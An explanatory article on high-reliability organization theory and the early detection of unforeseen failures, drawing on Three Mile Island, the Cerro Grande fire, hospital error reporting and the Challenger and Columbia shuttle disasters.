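# High-reliability theory and the early detection of unforeseen failures

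## Foreseeing failures or catching them early

High-reliability theory is a branch of organization studies that examines high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would suggest. The theory began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electric utility. A central claim of the theory is that HROs cope with failures nobody predicted because their staff notice these failures while they are small and contain them quickly.

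Engineers normally make a dangerous system safe by anticipating hazards and guarding against them before the system runs. Early detection happens during operation, when staff notice a failure while it is still small enough to correct, whether or not anyone had foreseen it. If nobody can write a complete list of hazards, safety depends a good deal on how well early detection can make up for the gaps.

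### What a hazard analysis does

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways in which a system could cause harm. The nuclear industry uses an elaborate form called probabilistic risk assessment, which the risk analyst Woody Epstein describes in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*. The analyst describes each possible event by a scenario *s*, a likelihood *l* and a set of consequences *c*. At a store of toxic chemicals, the scenario might be that a worker drops a canister from two metres, the likelihood "not very likely", and the consequences a broken canister, a floor that needs cleaning and no deaths. Analysts collect every such event they can think of and plot probability against severity. Managers or regulators then choose a cutoff on the curve, such as odds of one in a million, and accept the risk of anything less likely. More likely events get a safeguard, such as a procedure,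 a barrier or a backup.

Analysts draw two kinds of diagram to find the scenarios. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward depending on whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and traces back to the failures that could cause it. A committee under Norman Rasmussen used both in the Reactor Safety Study, which it wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975.

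Both diagrams include only what someone thought to put in them. Epstein concedes that in his own field there will always be events that no one imagined and combinations that no one considered. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations, since a plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. Software can check combinations whose effects the analysts have modelled, but it cannot add an interaction that they left out.

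Epstein credits Herb Hecht, a colleague on a 1991 risk assessment of space shuttle software, with observing that rarely used code in well-tested software fails more often than code in constant use, and that failures from rare conditions have worse consequences. Testing has already removed the easy faults. Epstein believes the same holds for well-run industrial plants, though he offers no plant measurements to support this. If he is right, the accidents that remain after a good hazard analysis are fewer and stranger. However, Hecht also found that all the software that failed under three rare conditions also failed under two, perhaps less severely, and three-quarters of what failed under two also failed under one. A first odd failure may therefore be a useful warning of a worse one.

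### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

The standard example of an incomplete list of foreseen failures is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started as designed. But readings from the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit, suggested that the circuit was getting too full, while pressure in the core was falling. The operators followed their training and cut back the pumps, which left the core short of water.

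In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his own theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow counts four failures in the Three Mile Island accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one alone, but together the failures interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, and over half the core melted. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived had an insight that Perrow credits with saving the rest of the core.

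Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property, while an assembly line mostly does not. Tight coupling means that a system has little slack, so one failure quickly causes others. A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they are rare but impossible to rule out.

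Perrow's argument casts doubt on early detection as much as on hazard analysis. He wrote in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the signals preceding a normal accident serve as warnings only in retrospect. Operators who face an incomprehensible event usually assume that something familiar is happening and act on that assumption. Tight coupling then leaves them little time to discover that they were wrong. He also argued that fast, tightly coupled processes call for central control, while unexpected interactions call for decisions by the operators closest to them, and he doubted that an organization could have both at once.

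Perrow's own article shows that Three Mile Island is a less clear example of an unforeseeable failure than this suggests. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described the dynamics of the accident in a memo that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977 and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, in April 1978. A very similar accident had also begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. There too, a relief valve failed and the operators cut back the pumps. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated and urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. People had therefore identified the hazard, but the other half of prior anticipation, guarding against it, failed. Perrow's answer is that there are far too many such warnings to heed. Utilities were sending the Commission some 2,000 reports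 of significant events a year, and the one that mattered could be identified only in hindsight.

Davis-Besse is also a case of successful early detection. Its operators made the same mistake, but they quickly found the faulty valve and bypassed it before the core was damaged. The reactor was running at only about nine percent of capacity, which gave them slack that the crew at Three Mile Island did not have.

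In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree with Perrow that designers cannot thoroughly analyze or test a complex system before use, but they object to his sorting of whole industries by complexity and coupling. Nuclear weapons and aircraft fall in his most dangerous group, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial aircraft very rarely crash. Mining, which he rated as much less complex, has a long record of deaths. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from a rough idea of how often they failed. It is easier to defend the narrower thesis that complexity makes hazard lists incomplete, and that how much this matters depends on the particular design.

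### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew a different lesson from the accident. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident began, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try a new technology without a guarantee against error. He argued that people can anticipate risks only from experience or theory. If they reject experience as too dangerous, they must rely on theory, which sets no limit on the risks to consider because the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have. Guarding against all of them costs so much that small producers drop out, leaving a few large organizations with uniform methods. An unexpected failure then does more damage because the resources for dealing with it have been spent on prevention.

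Wildavsky called the alternative to foreseeing failures "resilience", meaning the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. In energy policy, this meant keeping a variety of power sources, guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous threats, and dealing with the others as they appeared.

Wildavsky did not think that resilience was enough on its own. "Leaving everything to resilience would overload capability for response," he wrote. He thought the real choice lay in the balance between resilience and anticipation, but found it much less evident how to strike that balance. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), an earlier essay, offers a partial rule. In a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".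 A decade later, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky still allowed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but judged resilience the better strategy in most cases.

Early detection shares features with both anticipation and resilience. Like resilience, it requires no advance knowledge of the particular failure, but it has to work before serious harm occurs, as anticipation does.

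### The Berkeley studies

The founders of HRO research were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine attack pilot; Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training; and Karlene Roberts, a scholar of organizational behavior. According to Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, they were puzzled that some organizations running demanding technology were doing much better than the existing literature, including Perrow's work, implied. That literature suggested that such organizations would eventually fail badly. The group was also reluctant to adopt Wildavsky's trial-and-error approach, because in some organizations a single error could do too much damage to allow a second trial.

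The researchers chose three cases: the electricity grid of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, the federal air traffic control system, and flight operations on two Navy carriers. They later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time over three years, watching from different parts of the ship and learning some of the jobs.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that no one on or off an aircraft carrier could know every task needed to fly its aircraft safely, or the order of those tasks. Almost the entire crew turned over about every forty months. The Navy's written guidelines amounted to "the book of historical errors", ruling out actions that had gone wrong before and giving little guidance on how to do things well. The manuals and constant training anticipated mainly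 failures that had already happened, and did not look much like a complete hazard analysis. The most junior sailor on the deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and faced no punishment for a false alarm.

Rochlin later set out criteria for identifying an HRO, which Roberts reproduces in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Under two of these criteria, an HRO is reluctant to learn its primary task by trial and error, and it has to respond to events that its members can at most bound in general terms. The second criterion nearly implies that any list of those events will be incomplete.

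The group picked organizations that already had good records, and Roberts acknowledges that most later research has done the same. Studies designed this way can describe how reliable organizations work, but cannot by themselves show that the practices produced the records. Leveson and colleagues suggest that these systems succeed partly because they have more slack than they seem to. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft well apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. The disagreement with Perrow became famous only in 1993, when the political scientist Scott Sagan set the two theories against each other in a history of accidents and close calls with US nuclear weapons.

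### From structures to practices

The early Berkeley work had mostly catalogued the conditions under which reliable organizations operate. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) instead describes what people in these organizations do from moment to moment, and identifies five practices. Weick and Sutcliffe now call the combination mindful organizing.

- *Preoccupation with failure*: staff treat any lapse or near miss as a possible symptom of trouble in the whole system.
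- *Reluctance to simplify*: they distrust the first familiar explanation and look for dissenting views.
- *Sensitivity to operations*: they keep a current picture of what is happening on the front line.
- *Commitment to resilience*: they train and improvise so that errors stay small and the system keeps running.
- *Deference to expertise*: they let the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever that person's rank.

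Weick and colleagues meant this as an answer to Perrow, who treated a system's complexity and coupling as more or less given. They argued that mindful staff understand more of the complexity and loosen the coupling by interrupting and redirecting the technology.

The word "anticipation" has two meanings in this literature. Wildavsky used it for predicting and preventing dangers before any damage occurs. In the second edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) group the first three practices under the capacity to anticipate problems and the last two under the capacity to contain them. When Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) write in the third edition that handling unexpected disruptions takes both anticipation and resilience, they are mostly recommending early detection, rather than the hazard lists that a reader of Wildavsky would expect.

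An example from the 2007 edition shows the difference. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico lit a planned fire to clear brush. It escaped and caused $1 billion in damage. The burn plan, which rated the burn's difficulty and arranged for reserve crews, was anticipation in Wildavsky's sense. On the first night, the crew could not put out the inner edge of a strip they had burned as a firebreak, a sign that the fire was more active than the plan assumed. Reading that sign correctly would have been anticipation in Weick and Sutcliffe's sense, even though the fire was already burning. The two senses overlap somewhat, since Weick and Sutcliffe also want organizations to spell out in advance the mistakes they must avoid.

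### A strong and a weak claim

The claim about HROs can take two forms. In the strong form, early detection replaces foresight, so an organization that notices and contains failures well enough does not need even a good list of hazards. In the weak form, early detection supplements foresight by catching some of the failures not on the list, but the organization still needs the list.

The founding texts support only the weak form. Aircraft carrier crews combined alertness with manuals and constant drills. Weick and Sutcliffe write that the best high-reliability organizations know they have not deduced every way their systems can fail, which is a reason to use detection alongside analysis rather than in place of it. The strong form is still tempting where hazard analysis is difficult, because it promises safety without that analysis.

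Whether either form holds in a given system depends largely on time. Let *D* be the detection delay, the time between the start of a failure and its recognition by someone able to act on it. Let *C* be the time that person then needs to contain it, and *H* the time from the start of the failure to serious harm. Early detection prevents the harm only if

*D* + *C* < *H*.

Perrow's two properties both make this inequality harder to satisfy, since complexity lengthens *D* and tight coupling shortens *H*. The weak claim requires the inequality to hold for a fair share of unlisted failures, while the strong claim requires it to hold for almost all of them, including any that give no sign until the harm is done. Even a very high detection rate may not be enough, because if a hundred unlisted failures begin in a year and the staff catch ninety-nine, they still miss one. An electric utility can probably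 survive that, but it is much harder to accept where the missed failure might be of the kind that Wildavsky and Weiner set apart, from which nobody recovers.

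## How small failures are noticed

Three of the five practices that Weick and Sutcliffe describe help people notice early that something is wrong: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, and sensitivity to operations. Each draws on a different kind of information.

### The three practices

Preoccupation with failure means paying attention to lapses such as small errors, near misses and faulty equipment. Front-line staff report what they see, including their own mistakes, and the organization then asks what would happen if the lapse coincided with other small errors. Weick and Sutcliffe give the example of the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a release of 40 tons of toxic gas in December 1984 initially killed three thousand people. Gauges and alarms did not work, storage tanks malfunctioned, someone had failed to reinsert a plate that kept water out, the staff could not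 read the English-language manuals, and many experienced workers had left. Preoccupation with failure also means being suspicious of success, because organizations are tempted to trim their safety margins after a long run without trouble.

Reluctance to simplify applies to the ratings, categories and first diagnoses that people use to sum up a situation. Weick and Sutcliffe accept that people must simplify to coordinate work, but a label can hide important details. Reliable organizations therefore bring in people with varied experience, who question the accepted view and reopen the diagnosis if it does not fit. When an event seems familiar, people in these organizations treat that as a reason for concern, because a surface resemblance can hide a fatal difference. NASA's managers did the opposite in 2003, when they classed the debris strike on the space shuttle Columbia as "almost in-family",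 a kind of event they had largely analyzed before.

Sensitivity to operations requires a current picture of the work, which comes from the people doing it. In an interview with Diane Coutu of the *Harvard Business Review*, Weick described the operators who watch the control boards of a nuclear power plant. They notice when an automatic system does not respond as expected or when unusual readings appear, and they change procedures when the current one does not fit. These small, continual adjustments keep errors from accumulating. The picture also depends on how people get along, because when staff are afraid to speak up, the organization does not learn what it needs to know.

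### Strong responses to weak signals

The argument for the three practices is that a small failure gives small clues, which are hard to spot but easy to act on. By the time the clues are obvious, the failure has usually grown and is much harder to fix. Most people match their response to the size of the clue, so they do little when the failure is easiest to fix. Weick and Sutcliffe recommend responding strongly to weak signals instead, which they admit is counterintuitive. They are more cautious in the third edition of their book, where they advise people to act as weak signals "begin to crystallize" into longer chains of consequences. Waiting for a pattern to form avoids some false alarms, but it loses some of the time gained by noticing early.

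The argument depends on a sign appearing before the harm. This often happens with failures that develop gradually, such as a spreading fire or a growing crack. It does not happen with a part that breaks without warning, or with a backup that has stopped working but shows nothing unusual until someone needs it. Regular tests can reveal some hidden failures, but only in equipment that someone has thought to test.

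High-reliability theory also assumes that people can recognize a sign without knowing the hazard behind it, because they notice when something departs from what they expected. A control-room operator can see that a valve has not responded without knowing why or what might follow. This is probably the best reason to think that early detection can catch failures that no hazard analysis listed.

However, the method is limited by the quality of people's expectations. A failure that produces exactly the readings people expect will go unnoticed, however alert they are. People also tend to interpret new evidence as confirming what they already believe, especially once they have committed to a plan.

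### The Cerro Grande fire

Weick and Sutcliffe's main illustration is a planned burn at Bandelier National Monument, New Mexico, that escaped in May 2000. The monument is a few miles from the town of Los Alamos and its nuclear weapons laboratory. The National Park Service wanted to burn off vegetation that could feed a much larger wildfire. On the evening of 4 May, ten of its firefighters and ten from a crew called Black Mesa gathered near the summit of Cerro Grande. Paul Gleason, a renowned firefighter, came as an observer.

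The crew lit a one-acre test fire at 7:20 p.m. It behaved as expected, and at about 8:00 the burn boss, Mike Powell, decided to go ahead. The first job was to burn a strip about three feet wide around the edge of the area and put out both sides of it, so that the main fire would have no fuel to carry it across. At about 9:00 Powell decided to put out only the outer edge and let the inner edge burn.

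Weick and Sutcliffe write that the inner edge had been hard to extinguish, and they treat this as the first sign of an unexpectedly active fire. The National Park Service's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Investigation Report* (2000) and *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Board of Inquiry Final Report* (2001) instead link the decision to the crew's attempt to speed up slow progress. Both reports record a clearer sign an hour later, at about 10:00 p.m., when Powell walked back to the site of the test fire and found that flames had broken through the burned strip and were moving into the canyon faster than expected.

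Around midnight, or about an hour later according to the official chronology, Powell judged the Black Mesa crew too tired to work safely and sent them down the mountain. Weick and Sutcliffe count six people who stayed to hold the fire, four on the east side and two on the west. They had started work at 7:00 on Thursday morning, and some had spent the day carrying equipment up the slope.

Powell telephoned the dispatch office in Santa Fe at 3:17 a.m. By his account, he asked for a fresh crew of twenty by morning and the dispatcher told him to call back later. The dispatcher remembered Powell reporting on progress and saying he intended to order a crew in the morning. Weick and Sutcliffe give Powell's version and criticize the dispatcher for waiting for a supervisor who came in at 7:00. The National Park Service's board of inquiry noted that the facts were disputed, but concluded that Powell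 had conveyed no urgency and should have pursued the request more aggressively.

Gleason woke Powell at 6:00 and pressed him to get help. When Powell reached the dispatch office at about 7:30, the dispatcher asked whether he was declaring an escaped fire. Powell said he was trying to prevent one, and the dispatcher replied that he could not release crews until the fire had escaped. In *Lessons Learned From the Cerro Grande (Los Alamos) Fire*, testimony from the audit agency of the US Congress, Barry Hill (2000) traced this argument to an unclear policy. Park Service staff believed that the reserve crews named in their burn plan would come on request. The dispatcher and regional officials thought that reserves were only for planned fires that had already become wildfires. On their reading, the rules allowed a strong response only to a strong signal. The dispatcher eventually got around the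 rules by diverting a crew from another fire.

Gleason took over as burn boss at 10:00, and soon after, the fire crossed the line on the east side. A helicopter arrived at 10:30 without its water bucket, and the fresh crew reached the fire at 11:00. By 1:00 p.m. on Friday, Gleason had declared it a wildfire. Ed Hiatt, a firefighter on the burn, later said it began with a band of fire one inch wide that crept into fresh grass. It flared up again every time the crew thought they had put it out.

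Over the next two days, firefighters burned more ground to deprive the fire of fuel, which worked until Sunday. At 11:50 that morning, winds of up to 50 miles per hour began to drive the fire into the canyons. The fire destroyed 235 homes and burned 48,000 acres, and about 18,000 people had to evacuate.

### What the crew could have seen

Some warnings were available before the burn began. In the previous two weeks, four other planned fires in the region had got out of control. The US Forest Service stopped planned burning in the neighboring forest on the day of the Bandelier burn. Hill states that nobody told the Bandelier staff of this decision beforehand, but according to both Park Service reports, the dispatcher raised it when Powell called to announce the burn.

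Powell also knew by about 1:00 a.m. that the fire was moving fast, that half his original force was exhausted and that he needed replacements. He telephoned for help and persuaded a two-person engine crew to come at 6:00. He noticed the signs, but his response was too weak. He discovered the fast-moving fire at about 10:00 p.m., and the fresh crew arrived thirteen hours later, roughly an hour after the fire had crossed the line.

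The error in the burn's difficulty rating was much harder to see. Powell scored each feature of the burn as 1, 2 or 3 instead of using the Park Service's scale of 1, 3 or 5. His total of 87 indicated low to moderate difficulty. On the correct scale, the same judgments would have given 137, or moderate to high. Powell had filled in the form properly, but the version on the Park Service's own website was wrong, possibly because software had renumbered a list. Five federal agencies had access to the page, but nobody reported the mistake before investigators found it after the fire. The National Park Service's board believed that a higher rating would have put more firefighters on the mountain from the start, although no policy tied staffing to the score.

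Nothing that happened on the first night could have pointed clearly to the faulty form. The wrong total led the crew to expect an easier fire. There had been a hint during planning, however, when senior staff at the monument raised the original rating from low to moderate based on their own experience. They were right to distrust a simple number, as Weick and Sutcliffe would advise, but they corrected only part of the error and did not find its cause.

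The board lists extreme winds that nobody predicted among the five main causes of the escape, but it also notes an official warning of high westerly winds for both Saturday and Sunday. The danger was therefore known, though the wind may have been stronger than expected. Firefighters had been setting new fire on the west side of the burn area to widen the firebreaks, and Hill concludes that this led directly to the loss of control on Sunday. None of the officials on site expressed concern about this tactic during the fire. The official in charge later called it a tactical error and said he would not have done it with better information about the wind.

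A stronger early response might not have worked. The National Park Service's first investigators thought that enough crews on Friday might have held the fire at the line, and that it would then probably have slowed or stopped in the forest. Yet in the same report they found that the crews' late arrival did not affect the escape, a finding the board of inquiry rejected.

Cerro Grande is a fairly good example of strong responses to weak signals, but weaker evidence that alert staff can catch unforeseen failures. The burn plan addressed the risk of an escaped fire and listed two reserve aircraft and two crews that should have arrived within four hours. Nobody had foreseen that these reserves would take so long to arrive.

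Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. According to Hill, federal agencies carry out hundreds of planned burns a year, and the vast majority pass without incident. Some of those burns presumably also have tired crews and slow dispatchers. The board described the events that began on 4 May as typical of a planned burn. Weick and Sutcliffe do not report how often the same signs appear on burns that end well, which one would need to know to judge how well the signs predict an escape. In 2004 they joined fire managers at the site for a workshop on their methods, described in the USDA Forest Service's *Managing the Unexpected in Prescribed Fire and Fire Use Operations* (2004). The workshop's chair wrote that it would be unrealistic to guarantee that these methods would prevent further escapes.

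### Why staff have to report errors

Often only one person knows about a small failure, and that person may have caused it. In a well-known story from research on HROs, a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and later commended the sailor at a ceremony. Although the mistake had disrupted the whole ship's work, a reprimand would have taught everyone watching to keep quiet the next time.

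The best-known evidence comes from hospitals. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Trained medical investigators counted the errors, while Edmondson measured how well each unit worked as a team. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but the units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had higher rates of detected errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units seemed to be making more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

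Edmondson argued that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may have the larger influence where errors have serious consequences. To look into this, she asked a second researcher, who did not know what she had found or suspected, to observe the units and interview their staff. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said that mistakes were natural and that the drugs were too toxic for anyone to be afraid of telling the manager. Other units were punitive. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse who had made an error and "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Edmondson took these differences between units in the same hospital as evidence that the climate depends more on particular managers and doctors than on the hospital as a whole.

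The sample was only eight units, and some of the well-led ones may really have made more errors, perhaps because they gave more drugs or treated sicker patients. But the second researcher did not know the results, which makes Edmondson's explanation considerably more convincing than the error counts alone would.

If she is right, a low number of reported errors can mean that staff are careful or that they are afraid to report. This complicates research on whether mindful organizing works. Vogus and Sutcliffe, for example, use reported medication errors as the outcome in a study of safety practices in hospital nursing units. A practice that prevented some errors but encouraged nurses to report more of the rest could look useless or even harmful by that measure.

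### The cost of false alarms

An organization that encourages every report and responds strongly to weak signals will raise many false alarms. Their number depends mostly on how rare real precursors of accidents are.

Suppose that a plant carries out 10,000 operations and that one of them contains a real precursor of a serious accident. The staff are extremely good, and would catch such a precursor 99 percent of the time. They also raise a false alarm on one percent of the harmless operations. On average, the plant gets 0.99 real alarms and 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

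0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098,

or slightly under one percent. In other words, about one alarm in 102 is real.

Catching more precursors would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the staff caught every precursor, that share would be only about one percent. To make half the alarms real, they would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. Perrow's complaint that nuclear regulators received far too many warnings to heed was partly about this problem.

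It can still make sense to respond to every alarm. In this example, a strong response saves money on average if the accident would cost more than about 102 times as much as the response. A $1 billion fire would justify spending up to about $9.8 million on each alarm, far more than it costs to send twenty firefighters up a mountain for a day. This calculation favors responding because it assumes that a missed precursor always leads to the full loss, and that the response always prevents that loss and does no harm of its own.

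The harder problem may be how false alarms change people's behavior. Staff who have responded to a hundred of them are likely to respond more slowly to the next one, and colleagues who repeatedly have to stop work may press them to report less. The 99 percent detection rate in the example would then fall.

A less disruptive approach is to respond to the first alarm with a second check and save the most drastic measures for alarms that the check confirms. If the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about half the alarms it confirms will be real. The second check adds some delay and a few more misses, since the chance of catching the precursor drops from 99 to about 98 percent. The benefit depends heavily on independence, because two checkers who rely on the same faulty gauge will both be misled.

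## Why warnings that were seen are explained away

Since most alarms are false, staff who notice something odd still have to decide whether it matters. They may record a warning, discuss it for days and conclude that it is harmless. The detection delay *D* is therefore the time until someone notices a sign plus the time from then until someone able to act recognizes it as a danger. After the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, engineers needed about 23 hours to find film of debris hitting its left wing. The second part of the delay never ended, because the managers in charge still considered the strike harmless when the shuttle broke up on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

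### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner described this pattern before high-reliability theory existed. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on official inquiries into British accidents, he argued that a disaster usually has a long incubation period. An organization begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and rules based on those beliefs. Events that contradict the beliefs then accumulate, but people miss or misread them. Eventually a fire, a collapse or a similar event reveals what these events meant, and people revise their beliefs.

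Turner gave several reasons why the contradictions go unrecognized. People look elsewhere because of assumptions they share, or because a more conspicuous problem distracts them. Different groups hold pieces of the information and nobody puts them together. Experts dismiss complaints from outsiders, and people play down a danger even as it grows. One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. The heap had slipped before, and local people had complained about it.

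Turner started from disasters and worked backwards. This is a good way to find out how warnings get lost, but it cannot show how often similar contradictions accumulate without a disaster.

### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which people had seen the warnings and written them down. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept events that are not supposed to happen. It starts when equipment departs from what its designers predicted. Engineers analyze the departure, conclude that the system can tolerate it, and approve further use. When the same thing happens again, they use that decision as a precedent and compare the new event with the previous one instead of the original design, so it looks normal. If a slightly worse event follows, they can accept it by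 slightly widening their definition of normal. Each step goes through the proper reviews, so nobody has to break a rule.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) applied this explanation to both shuttle accidents and, borrowing Turner's phrase, called them "failures of foresight". It compared the engineers' accumulated experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. Vaughan helped write the chapter that makes this argument, so it is not independent confirmation of her theory.

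### The O-rings before Challenger

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping, the second as a backup for the first. The designers did not expect the gas to damage either ring.

Gas first eroded a primary ring in November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, and erosion appeared again in February 1984. Engineers then calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and laboratory tests showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. The design ruled out any erosion, but the engineers concluded from this margin of 0.005 inches that the shuttle could keep flying.

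A clearer warning came in January 1985, after a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights. Gas eroded a primary ring and reached the secondary one, blackening the putty between them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this meant the joint had nearly failed. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected erosion, but getting it was not a priority. They reasoned that the primary erosion was within their experience, that the secondary ring was undamaged and that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again. In April 1985 a primary ring in a different joint failed to seal at all, and gas eroded its backup. NASA made this a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint flight by flight.

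Several flights without damage usually followed each flight with damage, so the engineers were getting mixed signals. They were also working on a permanent repair. In the month before Challenger's last launch, NASA marked the joint problem as closed in its reporting system.

The evening before that launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. Leveson and colleagues point out that the decision to launch was made partly because people believed the backup ring would protect the shuttle if the primary ring failed. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

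The engineers had compared temperatures mainly among flights with damaged rings, where the pattern was weak. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, later included the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had shown damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. NASA had these figures before the launch, so the warning could have been found then by comparing all the flights.

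### Foam strikes before Columbia

Columbia's problem was the insulating foam on its external fuel tank. The shuttle's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, because the tiles and panels that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were fragile. Yet on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Foam kept coming off after that, and staff increasingly treated the damage as something to repair between flights.

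NASA's labels for problems made warnings easier to explain away. An "in-family" problem was one that staff had experienced, analyzed and understood before. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not eliminate but would tolerate. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or vehicle. After a large piece of foam broke off in 1992, one office closed the problem as an "accepted risk" and another as "no safety-of-flight issue".

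The shuttle Atlantis had a serious near miss in December 1988, when debris from a booster hit it. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks and found one tile missing. By luck, a thick aluminum plate lay behind the gap. The commander later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

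In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, Atlantis lost a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp, a thick wedge of insulation near where the shuttle joined the tank. The foam dented a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead asked for a study, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight.

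The case for continuing to fly rested largely on past success. According to a briefing slide, foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, three of which had known foam losses from the bipod ramp. Only those three flights tested whether a shuttle could survive such a loss. If each had carried a one-in-four chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been about a 42 percent chance that all three ended safely (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not shed foam. The Board later found that the ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, roughly one in ten.

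NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis after a design change but not after an anomaly. Staff could therefore keep detecting foam losses in flight without anyone having to reconsider the danger.

### Columbia's last flight

About 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of foam roughly two feet long hit the underside of Columbia's left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA case study (2011). Photo analysts had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in the ascent. They could not see the damage because one tracking camera had lost the shuttle, another was out of focus and a third showed only the top of the wing.

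The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives a more complicated account of the "almost in-family" label than Weick and Sutcliffe do. The contractor's engineers first classified the strike as out-of-family, which should have triggered a formal team under the shuttle program's direction. Instead, an informal Debris Assessment Team worked with little guidance. According to a log entry on 20 January, the debris seemed similar in size to the piece lost in October, and "almost" in-family is the Board's own description of what that comparison implied. However, the October piece had hit a booster, while this one had hit the wing.

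The team estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. But those tests had used projectiles of no more than three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. A similar calculation for the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, where the fatal breach turned out to be, predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than the ice used in the tests.

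The engineers knew how uncertain this was and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Staff at NASA and its contractors made three separate requests:

- On 17 January Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to arrange military images.
- On 21 January a contractor's manager, Bob White, asked another NASA manager, Lambert Austin, what it would take to get them.
- The same day, the assessment team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed a request to his superiors in engineering.

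Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the images, and they said no. She did not ask the assessment team. NASA cancelled the request on the morning of 22 January, within 90 minutes of making it. Spaceflight Now, a space news site, reported that the transcripts of the management team's meetings contain no discussion of the effort to get images.

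The assessment team heard that it could have pictures only if it showed a "mandatory need". That meant demonstrating serious damage, which it could not do without pictures. NASA engineers, who normally had to prove that a flight was safe, now had to prove that it was unsafe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

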